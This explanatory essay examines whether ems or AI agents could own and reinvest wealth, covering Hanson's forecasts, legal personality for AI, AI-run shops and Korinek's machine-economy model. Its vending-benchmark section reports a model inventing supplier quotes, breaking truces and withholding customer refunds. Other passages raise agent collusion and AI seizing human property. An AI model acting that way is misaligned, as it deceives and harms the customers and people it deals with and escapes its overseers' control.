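Caplan thinks ems would own nothing. He expects that employers would copy the most docile workers, and that humans would own the ems and all the wealth. Hanson replied that he had not ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, since threats of pain are a poor way to motivate creative work. Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of death and succeeded quickly.

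The disagreement matters more for who is rich than for where selection for reinvestment operates. If wages are close to subsistence, selection acts mainly on the owners of capital, whether they are humans, investment funds or the few clans that have managed to save.

### People as retired investors

Humans would start with nearly all the capital from which the em economy grew. Hanson argued in 1994 that humans could lose their wages and still become richer if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to ems. According to the book, people without assets would probably starve unless they received charity or government support, stole, or found work serving other humans.

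In the book, Hanson also forecasts that human wealth would grow rapidly but eventually become a small fraction of the total, because humans would choose worse investments than ems and spend more of their investment income.

Impatience seems a weak reason in an economy growing this fast. Capital that doubles every month returns about 830% a year, so people who reinvested only half of their income would spend more than four times their wealth each year. If they did this while ems reinvested everything, the human share would fall from 99% to 61% in one year and to about 2% in two. But by the growth formula used earlier, a person with a discount rate of 5% and an aversion to uneven consumption (θ) of 1 would reinvest more than 99% of their income.

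Fast ems might be less patient than slow ones. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person and discounts the future by 1% for each year it experiences has a discount rate of 1,000% per calendar year. That is higher than the return on capital, so the em would spend its savings instead of adding to them. Hanson noted in 1994 that investing would appeal less to fast ems with unchanged values and that high interest rates would encourage slower individuals to save. His later forecast therefore holds only if slow ems manage the money or selection has made fast ems extraordinarily patient.

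Poor investments are a better reason, but they could take a long time to matter. If human wealth doubled every five weeks and em wealth every month, the human share would fall only from 99% to about 92% in two years. The em era might end before humans became minor owners.

Humans might lose their property much sooner by force. Hanson hopes that ems would treat humans as people now treat the retired. Robbing retired people would threaten the laws and financial institutions that everyone else depends on, and many younger people have personal ties to retirees. Ems that planned to retire would have another reason to object to such theft. In 1994 he argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so the safest policy would be to let ems live, work and trade with humans instead of banishing or enslaving them.

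Caplan replied that even a small risk would add up quickly. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year. The figure is correct for a hundred generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, a human year would contain 40 generations and the risk would be about 18%, which is still very high. The calculation also assumes that every generation is equally dangerous. If the danger depended mostly on how stable em institutions were, several peaceful generations would be evidence that the risk was lower than first estimated.

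Hanson did not dispute the figure. He answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era.

### Funds that keep their earnings

Hanson's forecast about funds does not depend on ems. In *Dreamtime Finance*, his Overcoming Bias post praising the Kelly rule, he argues that today's investors behave very differently from the investors that long competition would produce. The prices of similar assets reflect information well, but the overall level of share or land prices swings widely for reasons largely unrelated to future profits or rents. He calls the present a "dreamtime" because selection has not had time to remove such behaviour.

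Hanson expects that either the world will coordinate to block funds that reinvest most of their gains and roughly follow the Kelly rule, or those funds will eventually dominate asset prices. If they do, he predicts that the great booms and crashes will end and interest rates will fall sharply. Governments and businesses would then have stronger reasons to consider distant effects such as climate change, because a low interest rate gives future costs and benefits more weight today. Hanson says he would welcome this.

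Rates would fall because a fund that never intends to spend has no reason to prefer a gain now to an equal gain later, except that it could invest the earlier gain. Leaving risk aside, a fund that reinvests everything grows at the rate of return, r. Once such funds own nearly all wealth, total wealth also grows at r, so r can't stay above the economy's growth rate. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, r would settle near 2%.

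The same reasoning gives a return of about 830% in an economy that doubles every month, so Hanson's prediction of low interest rates applies to a slow-growing economy. The prediction is compatible with his 1994 suggestion that fast ems could raise interest rates, because selection can remove impatience while rapid growth keeps returns high.

Hanson thinks no such fund dominates today because of the law. He thinks many people would gladly leave money to grow for centuries and then be paid to distant descendants who remember their names or pray to their gods, but courts refuse to enforce many such arrangements. He doubts that this barrier will last in a large, decentralized world.

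He also asks how long it would take funds as large as those of famous investors such as Warren Buffett to dominate prices. A fund that began with one part in 5,000 of all wealth, earned 5% a year and reinvested it all would take about 430 years to own half of everything if everyone else's wealth grew at 3% a year. A fund founded in 1900 with the same advantage would so far have increased its wealth only about twelvefold relative to everyone else's. Slow growth is therefore enough to explain why no modern fund dominates, even without a legal barrier.

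A monastery that began with a millionth of all wealth and kept an advantage of two percentage points for 800 years would own about 90% of everything, but no medieval foundation does. Religious foundations spent much of their income, and rulers seized many of their estates, as Henry VIII did in England in the 1530s. If funds that grow two percentage points faster than everyone else lose an average of 2% of their wealth each year to seizure, fraud or mismanagement, they gain no share as a group. Hanson's forecast is conditional on nobody stealing the money, but neither of his two outcomes allows for scattered losses of this kind keeping such funds small without any worldwide coordination.

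### Planning for the distant future

Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, applies similar reasoning to planning. He argues that competition has always rewarded control over the future, but mostly through short-term behaviour. Animals plan parts of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter, and modern organizations can manage modest plans over a few years. If competition lasts long enough, he expects it to produce families, firms, nations or other groups that care about the distant future and plan for it well, and he expects them to dominate.

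Hanson considers this one of the most important events that could happen, because he thinks people now neglect the future and tolerate avoidable risks of extinction. He also believes any group can begin alone, since long-term planning benefits whoever does it.

Long-term plans are usually bad. A manager may lose their job if a five-year plan fails, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can finish their career before anyone finds out whether it worked. Hanson suggests rewarding accurate long-term forecasts through prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He also suggests giving slow ems control over long-term decisions or, if there are no ems, freeing some investment organizations from tight human control and letting competition select the ones that grow best.

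Hanson admits that creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people "gives me pause". But he argues that if people discount the future, insisting that their preferences always prevail means neglecting the future forever, and he fears that this may be too great a sacrifice.

His own account of history suggests that competition might take a very long time to produce such planners, since thousands of years of it have produced organizations that plan only a few years ahead. The benefits he hopes for might also come late, because a fund that grows by reinvesting its income has little financial reason, while it is still small, to pay for preventing global disasters on its own. A fund that holds one part in 5,000 of all wealth bears only about that fraction of the financial loss from such a disaster, whereas a fund that owned half of everything would have a strong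 reason to pay for prevention.

Two years later, Hanson repeated the forecast in his Overcoming Bias post *Abstract Views Are Coming* and added that future elites would reason more abstractly.

### If AI arrives before ems

Alexander accepted much of Hanson's account of em society but doubted that ems would come before human-level AI. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had advanced in twenty years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way to matching humans, which suggested that human-level AI was centuries away. Alexander objected that larger surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years and that Hanson had not questioned neuroscientists in the same way. He added that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that did not flap its wings, and that researchers were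 struggling to simulate even a worm with very few neurons.

The writer Calum Chace called Hanson's position dogmatic. In Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that it was no more dogmatic than expecting AI first. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he was slightly more cautious about growth. He predicted a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double every few months or faster.

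Hanson's view that ems will come first looks much weaker in 2026, when AI systems do much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But much of his economic argument applies to any worker that is software. If AI systems can do a job and anyone can run more copies, competition should push the price of that work towards the cost of the hardware, and the owners who reinvest most should gain capital.

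Hanson's description of these workers is harder to apply to AI systems. Ems begin with human desires, and Alexander feared that competition would remove those desires as employers edited out leisure, love and any thought unrelated to work. In the extreme case he described, firms run by algorithms would produce only for one another. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks, wandering thoughts and personal relationships help people work well, so competitive ems would keep many human traits, although he offered no long-term assurances. AI systems need not have started with those traits. An em would also remember earning and owning things as a person, whereas an AI system begins as a product someone else owns.

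## Whether AI systems can own and reinvest what they earn

When an AI system earns money today, a person or company decides whether to reinvest the profit, for example in more computers, or spend it on something else. The system does not own the money merely because its work earned it. Whether selection for reinvestment would favour AI systems themselves, or only the people who own them, depends on who is entitled to the money and who decides how to use it.

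### Three ownership arrangements

AI systems are normally property. A retailer that uses one to set prices keeps the profit and grows wealthier. A better system may raise the retailer's return on capital, but the retailer still decides how much of the profit to reinvest.

In an AI-run firm with passive shareholders, the AI managers decide in practice how much profit to keep, because nobody with a vote objects. The shareholders' wealth still grows. Suppose such a firm has capital of 1,000, earns 100 and keeps all of it. A 1% stake rises in value from 10 to 11. Its owner can sell shares worth 1 and spend the money, leaving her with 10 again even though the firm has grown by 10%. So the managers determine how fast the firm grows, but who ends up owning it depends on how much each shareholder saves. If the firm never pays anything out, though, shareholders as a group can spend its profits only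 by selling shares to new investors.

Wealth leaves human ownership only if AI agents own themselves. A self-owning agent would decide how much to reinvest and would keep the resulting wealth, with no human entitled to a dividend. After paying for electricity, repairs and hardware, it could reinvest everything left and grow at the full rate of return.

| Arrangement | Who decides the reinvestment rate | Whose wealth grows |
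|---|---|---|
| AI as property | The human owner | The owner's |
| AI-run firm with passive shareholders | The AI managers, unless shareholders overrule them | The shareholders' |
| Self-owning AI agent | The agent | The agent's |

### What the law allows

Owning property requires legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies have it, but AI systems generally do not. Some American states have ruled it out by statute. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024.

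The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control property without becoming a legal person. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) describes a four-step procedure that uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members.

1. A person sets up a company and is its only member.
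2. She writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money and the software to the company.
4. She resigns as a member. If the company survives, it still owns the assets and must still follow the software.

The company would be the legal owner, so a statute that only denies personhood to AI might not prevent the arrangement. A greater obstacle is that the company may not be able to continue without members, because a model statute that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without any. The arrangement works only if the operating agreement can override that rule, or if two companies can own each other so that each always has a member.

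The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. A court might well agree with Scherer, since legislatures did not write these laws with ownerless software in mind. The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies, but considered this dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because there would be no human to arrest. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because companies can easily move between jurisdictions and states compete to register them.

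Software can also control money that it doesn't legally own. A program can store the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone who has the key can spend what is in the wallet. But the program could not sue a thief, anyone able to read its memory could copy the key, and its developer could switch it off. A promoter's claim that an agent "owns" its wallet therefore means little if anyone else has the key or controls the computer the agent runs on.

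#### The case for giving AI systems property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue on grounds of human safety, not AI welfare, that the law should let highly capable AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue for harm.

Suppose an AI system has goals its makers did not intend. People can switch it off, and it has no right to keep anything it earns, so it has little to lose by attacking them. People who realize this have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They think a right not to be harmed would change little, but that property and enforceable contracts would allow many small trades, so each side would lose a long series of future gains if it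 started a fight.

The argument depends on trade remaining worth more to the AI system than what it could take by force. If the system reinvested more than people did, its share of wealth would rise and it might need less from them, so the rights that at first gave it a reason to keep the peace could later weaken that reason. Someone would also have to enforce the contracts against both sides, including a system that might be able to move its money and software abroad.

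#### Names, records and assets to seize

Property rights for AI systems would need supporting institutions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that markets depend on systems of identity that people take for granted. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. AI agents have no comparable system, and the paper describes two ways to make them accountable.

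The law could make a registered person or company legally responsible for everything an agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are starting to give agents instructions as broad as "go make $1 million".

Alternatively, the law could treat agents like companies and let others sue them directly. Successful claimants could then collect damages only if the agent had assets of its own. This kind of legal personality would therefore require agents to own property as well as allow them to. The requirement might slow their growth. If an agent had to keep a fifth of its capital in safe assets that returned 2%, and earned 10% on the rest, its capital could grow by at most 8.4% a year.

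Hadfield and Koh also discuss records of past conduct, which would help customers avoid agents that break contracts, and licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. Agents might erase or falsify their records. An agent that could copy itself might leave its debts with one copy and keep trading as another, so a register would have to define what counts as the same agent.

### Shops run by AI

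In the best-documented business experiments, AI agents make decisions with other people's money. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude's instructions said that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025), but legally it owned nothing. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

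The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. For a time it also told people to send payments to an account that did not exist.

By December 2025, newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Some of the most effective changes were ordinary office procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% under it, but it tripled refunds, and Anthropic suspected that the business might have become profitable in spite of it. The two agents were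 ready to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

Anthropic still did not let the shopkeeper pay for purchases without a human. An agent that needs permission to buy stock cannot decide its own reinvestment rate. The business was also vulnerable to determined customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

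#### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an agent much more freedom in April 2026, when it opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The agent, Luna, runs on Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run the shop and manage its two human employees. It has ordered stock, set prices, interviewed applicants and hired painters. But Andon Labs owns the business. It also signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and is the legal employer of the staff, according to the news site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

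Luna predicted a profit within three months. Its founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported. The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, but Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude as the shop's manager, about as much as the shop's entire revenue.

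The shop's true loss may be larger than the fall in its budget. If it started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent about $60,000. Five months of rent and the bill for Claude come to about $57,500, which leaves only about $2,500 for wages and stock, so Andon Labs probably pays some costs separately.

Luna made some basic mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before it dismissed the employee.

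One new shop is weak evidence about what AI agents could earn, and Andon Labs opened it mainly to find out where such agents fail. Many shops run by people also lose money in their first few months. But Luna is clearly not funding itself, which would require it to cover all its costs, including computing, from sales.

The selection argument requires saving habits that persist, and even a profitable Luna might not have a lasting habit of saving. Andon Labs chooses Luna's underlying model and told KTVU that it plans to replace that model whenever a better one appears. A new model might run the shop differently.

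#### Simulated vending machines

AI agents have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The news site Futurism reported that models start with $500 and that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best AI result.

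GPT-6 Astra multiplied its starting $500 about 31 times in a simulated year of running a vending machine. A second $500 would earn much less, because the machine has only so many customers. The test measures how well a model runs one small business, not how well it would choose between expanding that business, starting another and paying out the profit.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

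OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds, so withholding refunds was not necessary for success. In a real shop, customers who were denied refunds might sue or stop buying. The human owner would bear that cost, whereas a self-owning agent would have to pay it from its own capital.

### An economy of software agents

The agents in these shops have no wealth of their own. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an artificial economy in which agents have their own accounts, though these exist only inside the experiment. All the agents run on the same language model and differ mainly in their written instructions. They work together on tasks such as maths problems, one step at a time.

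1. At each step, the agents whose instructions apply enter an auction. The highest bidder performs the step.
2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that performed the previous step and collects any reward the step earns.
3. From time to time, every agent pays rent. The system deletes agents that run out of money.
4. The system creates altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of agents that failed.

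Suppose one agent bids 3 for the right to plan a solution. A second agent then pays the planner 8 for the right to carry out the plan, and earns a reward of 10. The planner gains 5 and the second agent gains 2. The planner profits without earning a reward itself, because its plan was useful enough for another agent to pay for the next step.

This process improved performance on several kinds of task. On a standard set of maths problems, the market's share of correct answers rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. A single agent working alone with the same model scored 51.9%. The market averaged 43.9% across runs, so it did not reliably beat the single agent. On financial research questions, the market averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent. Without corrected versions of failed agents, the market's average fell to 26.0%.

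Qi and colleagues set the rules that determine which agents succeed, including what earns a reward, how much rent to charge and how much money each new agent receives. On the maths problems, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the average score to 41.8%, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%. The system also sets each newcomer's bid slightly above its competitors' bids, which guarantees it one trial, and then never changes the bid. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system restores the survivors' accounts and runs the task again.

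The agents also cannot reinvest what they earn. A rich agent cannot raise its bid, buy equipment or pay for its own copies, because the system makes the copies and gives them their starting money. Wealth is a score that determines which agents survive and are copied. The experiment therefore shows selection for profitable behaviour under fixed rules, but it does not test whether agents that save more would take over. To test that, agents would need to be able to choose between spending their money and using it to expand.

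Even within these rules, selection doesn't always favour useful work. Qi and colleagues show that an agent that keeps bidding more than its work is worth will eventually go bankrupt. But colluding agents can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money, because payments between its members cancel out. The designers of an experiment can rewrite the rules when they discover such a group, but in a real economy the group could spend money on lawyers and lobbyists to prevent that.

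## An economy in which machines earn and spend for themselves

Economists count a person's purchase of bread as consumption, but they count a company's purchase of a computer as investment because the computer is meant to serve somebody else. Anton Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) drops this distinction. It models an economy that people share with "artificially intelligent agents", machines that use resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. The model treats a worker's bread and a machine's electricity alike as absorption of resources, since both keep their users running.

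Korinek reads national accounts the same way in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), counting American investment as machine absorption and putting it at 18% of spending in 2018, compared with 68% for human consumption. The 18% is rough because it includes houses, which serve people, and leaves out most of what firms spend on running their computers, which the accounts treat as a cost of production. People also owned all of these machines, whereas the model's more surprising results concern machines that keep what they earn.

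### The model

People and machines do the same three things in the model. They supply work, they absorb part of what the economy produces, and their numbers grow or shrink according to how much each of them absorbs:

L′ = G(x) × L.

Here L is the number of people or machines now, L′ is the number in the next period, x is what each one absorbs, and G is a growth function. Numbers stay constant when G equals 1, which happens when people absorb the subsistence level, s<sub>h</sub>, and machines absorb the upkeep level, s<sub>m</sub>. In one version of the human growth function, a population that absorbs only 90% of subsistence shrinks by 10% a period, leaving natural growth aside. L measures capacity for work, so improving a machine has the same effect as building another one. A machine in the model must turn resources into more machine capacity, but it need not be conscious.

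Output depends on work and on something in fixed supply:

Y = T<sup>α</sup>(A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>.

- Y is total output.
- T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy, which nobody can make more of.
- L<sub>h</sub> and L<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of people and machines.
- A<sub>h</sub> and A<sub>m</sub> are their productivities, the amount of work that each person or machine does.
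- α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T in a competitive market. Workers of both kinds receive the rest.

The sum in brackets is total work. If A<sub>m</sub> is 7 and A<sub>h</sub> is 1, one machine can replace seven people at any task. Because the amount of land is fixed, work has diminishing returns, so each additional worker, human or machine, lowers the pay of all the others.

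### Who owns the land

Such an economy can stabilize with many people and few machines, or the reverse. Korinek calls the range of efficient combinations the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short. At one end, the economy supports as many people as possible, and at the other, as many machines as possible.

If machines are unproductive, the human end has none of them, because each would need more upkeep than it added to output. With α of 0.3, a machine has to do about 1.4 times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person does per unit of subsistence before machines help the economy support more people.

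The economy's position between the two ends depends on who owns the fixed factor, called land from here on. At the human end, people own all the land, and machines receive only what their work adds to output, which just covers their upkeep. Korinek remarks that these machines can be described as either human property or "emancipated but broke" without changing the allocation of resources. At the other end, the machines collect all the rent.

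The table gives the formula's results for T = 1, α = 0.3 and A<sub>m</sub> = 7, with human productivity, human subsistence and machine upkeep all equal to 1. Without machines, this land would support a population of 1, where the unit could be a million people or a billion.

| Share of land that people own | People | Machines | Output | Human wage, as a share of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
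| 100% | 14 | 27 | 41 | 14% |
| 50% | 11 | 54 | 65 | 12% |
| 10% | 3 | 85 | 88 | 10% |
| 0% | 0 | 94 | 94 | 10% |

Output is highest where there are no people, because machines spend the rent on more machines, while people spend it supporting more people. A person does a seventh as much work as machines using the same resources. The wage is far below subsistence in every row, including the first, where people own everything and live mainly on rent.

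Korinek suggests that large technology companies are early examples of his agents. They spend heavily on improving themselves (about $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden School of Business), their wealth grows, and their shareholders have little control. But as long as shareholders can sell their shares and spend the money, the companies belong at the human end of the frontier.

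### The wage at the machine end

The wage in the last row follows in three steps.

1. Machines own all the land and there are hardly any people, so machines absorb everything. Their number stops growing when output just covers their upkeep, which means that Y = s<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>.

2. Machines also do almost all the work, so total work is A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>. Dividing output by work gives s<sub>m</sub> ÷ A<sub>m</sub> for each unit of work.

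3. Workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output, and a person does A<sub>h</sub> units of work. Hence

human wage = (1 − α) × A<sub>h</sub> × s<sub>m</sub> ÷ A<sub>m</sub>.

With the numbers above, this is 0.7 ÷ 7, or 0.1. Someone could work full time and earn a tenth of what they need to stay alive. The amount of land no longer appears in the formula, because twice as much land would support twice as many machines and leave the wage unchanged.

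Machines do not live on wages either. Each earns 70% of its upkeep by working, and rent pays for the remainder.

Every doubling of machine productivity halves the wage but multiplies total rent about fivefold, so people who own land gain while people who own none lose. Before machines, the rent on all the land would have covered 30% of the original population's subsistence. In the machine economy, it would cover 28 times that population's subsistence. As a fallback, landowners can always refuse to trade with machines and farm their own land as before. In this example, about 3% of the land would be enough to support the whole original population.

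That assumes people share the rent. Actual ownership of land is very unequal, and somebody who owns none would have only the wage.

Landowners can also sell. Suppose a plot pays a constant rent of 100 a year. It is worth 2,000 to a person who discounts the future at 5%, and 5,000 to a machine that discounts it at 2%. Both gain from a sale at 3,000, but if the seller or the seller's heirs spend the money, they too end up with only the wage. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek lists greater patience and superior productivity among the ways machines could come to command more resources within the market. Outside the market, they might outwit people or use force. One remedy he proposes is a "human reservation", in which people hold restricted property rights, such as rights to land that they may use but not sell.

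### When people disappear from the model

Korinek states a general result for economies with many goods. If machines keep becoming more productive, both the human wage and the number of people tend to zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People stay at the human end of the frontier, because machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into what people consume.
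3. Human work is essential to something that machines need.

Denying machines property rights protects people's numbers but not their wage, which at the human end is A<sub>h</sub>s<sub>m</sub> ÷ A<sub>m</sub> and also falls towards zero as A<sub>m</sub> rises. This restriction is stricter than necessary in the one-good example, where the human population grows as rents rise if people keep any fixed share of the land. They die out only if they lose land faster than its rent grows. The prediction of human extinction therefore depends less on machines being productive than on machines acquiring nearly all the land, which is where selection for reinvestment would matter.

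Machines on Earth would probably need some of the same resources as people. A wheat field could hold solar panels instead, and if machines will pay twice as much for the field as wheat farmers do, bread becomes more expensive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that human and AI economies on a finite planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operates entirely in space. Even that economy would presumably have to start with resources from Earth. The paper adds that sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights, in which case owning land would not protect people.

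Falling wages are easier to compensate for in a model without a fixed factor. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages still lose value as machines accumulate, but a small share of the rapidly growing output would make up the workers' losses. Wages can also fall because of a temporary shortage, as in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which describes AI workers multiplying faster than the factories they need. It reports an estimate by Barnett of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. Such odds depend on guesses about how quickly the machines arrive, as well as on models of what would push wages that low.

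The third condition fails by definition under full automation. Korinek compares human workers to horses, which lived alongside people for centuries. Horses owned no farmland, and their numbers collapsed when tractors replaced them on farms. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would be replaced in the same way.

However, human work might keep its value without being strictly essential if machines are poor substitutes for it. Edhan and Hellman find that accumulating artificial labour lowers workers' income if it is a close substitute for human labour and raises it otherwise. A similar change to Korinek's formula shows how close a substitute machines must be for wages to fall. Suppose that when human wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, employers use e% more machines per worker. In the original formula, e is infinite. With α of 0.3, adding machines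 lowers the wage only if e is greater than about 3.3.

### Whether the economy needs human buyers

Many people find a machine economy implausible because somebody has to buy the output. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that AI companies are worth little without customers who can afford their products. He hopes that their leaders will realize how much they need a public with money to spend.

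*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the worry. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but the workers' lost spending hurts every firm. With ten equal firms, each would bear only about a tenth of the lost sales that its own layoffs cause. In the extreme case, all of them replace their entire workforce, although every firm would have made more profit if they had held back. The incentive is real, but the extreme outcome of "zero demand" also depends on a simplification in the basic version of the model, where the firms' owners buy none of the industry's output.

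Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten of each per day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

He also works through an example of a larger economy, in which labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Output falls from 100 to about 52, even though prices have dropped by 30%.

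This calculation leaves out investment, which owners' savings normally fund. When Imas adds it, output still falls if interest rates cannot go low enough for firms to borrow everything that owners save. To prevent the fall, firms would have to invest more than half of all output, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities. He doubts that real economies would shrink this way, partly because people keep finding new things to want and partly because governments would step in.

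Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. At the machine end of his frontier, machines buy power, metal and repairs from one another. They can use everything they produce, because whatever they don't need for upkeep goes into building more machines.

Demand therefore depends on whether those who receive the income always want more output, not on whether they are human. The owners in Imas's example are human and buy too little, while the machines in Korinek's buy everything. An investor who builds machines only to sell to consumers will stop when the consumers run out of money, but one who wants more machines for their own sake will keep building.

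Changing this one assumption reverses the result. Suppose one of the ten owners wants as many machines as possible, and existing machines can build new ones. His tenth of the machines can produce 1,000 items' worth a day, so the island's output rises from 200 to nearly 1,200. It keeps rising as he adds machines, whatever the other nine do. Demand collapses only if every owner has had enough, and competition for wealth favours owners who still want more.

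Experimental evidence on whether AI systems would behave like buyers is limited. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes agents that needed energy to keep operating and had limited resources, but no explicit economic instructions. They produced things, traded, temporarily supported one another and bargained over access to opportunities. However, the experimenters built the need for energy into the environment, so this is weak evidence that AI agents elsewhere would want anything for themselves.

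Reich's argument is strongest during the transition, when most spending is still human consumption and a firm that loses its human customers may have no others. Under full automation, owners who want more capital could sell to each other, and they would have no selfish reason to keep the public solvent.

Growth statistics might not reveal the change. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that if AI systems own property and choose what to consume, world output will reflect their preferences as well as people's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related outcome, a "Hollow Economy" in which agents absorb capital and computing power to pursue targets of no use to people, eventually crowding out real consumption. In the table above, output more than doubles as people's share of the land falls from 100% to zero.

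## How the human share of wealth would shrink

In Korinek's model, people die out only if machines acquire nearly all the land. Machines could do this without force if they saved more than people did. But a transfer of wealth through saving alone would take generations, and people could grow much richer while it happened.

Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and self-owning AI agents own 1%. Both earn the same return. Each year people consume 3% of their wealth, the agents consume 0.5% of theirs, and both reinvest the rest. The agents' wealth then grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster, so the two shares are equal after

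ln 99 ÷ 0.025 ≈ 184 years.

| Years | Human share | Human wealth at a 2% return (start = 1) | Human wealth at a 5% return (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 89% | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 184 | 50% | 0.16 | 40 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05 | 400 |

At a 20% return, human wealth grows 17% a year throughout, doubling about every four years. Growth this fast could hardly last 184 years, because human wealth would increase 37-trillion-fold. The human share falls at the same speed whatever the return, as in the earlier comparison of owners who differed only in patience. With an aversion to uneven consumption (θ) of 1, people and agents would behave this way if people discounted the future at 3% and agents at 0.5%.

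### What changes the speed

| Change to the example | Gap in growth rates | Years until shares are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 points | 184 |
| Agents start with 0.1% of wealth | 2.5 points | 276 |
| Agents start with 10% | 2.5 points | 88 |
| People consume 1% of their wealth | 0.5 points | 919 |
| People consume 5% | 4.5 points | 102 |
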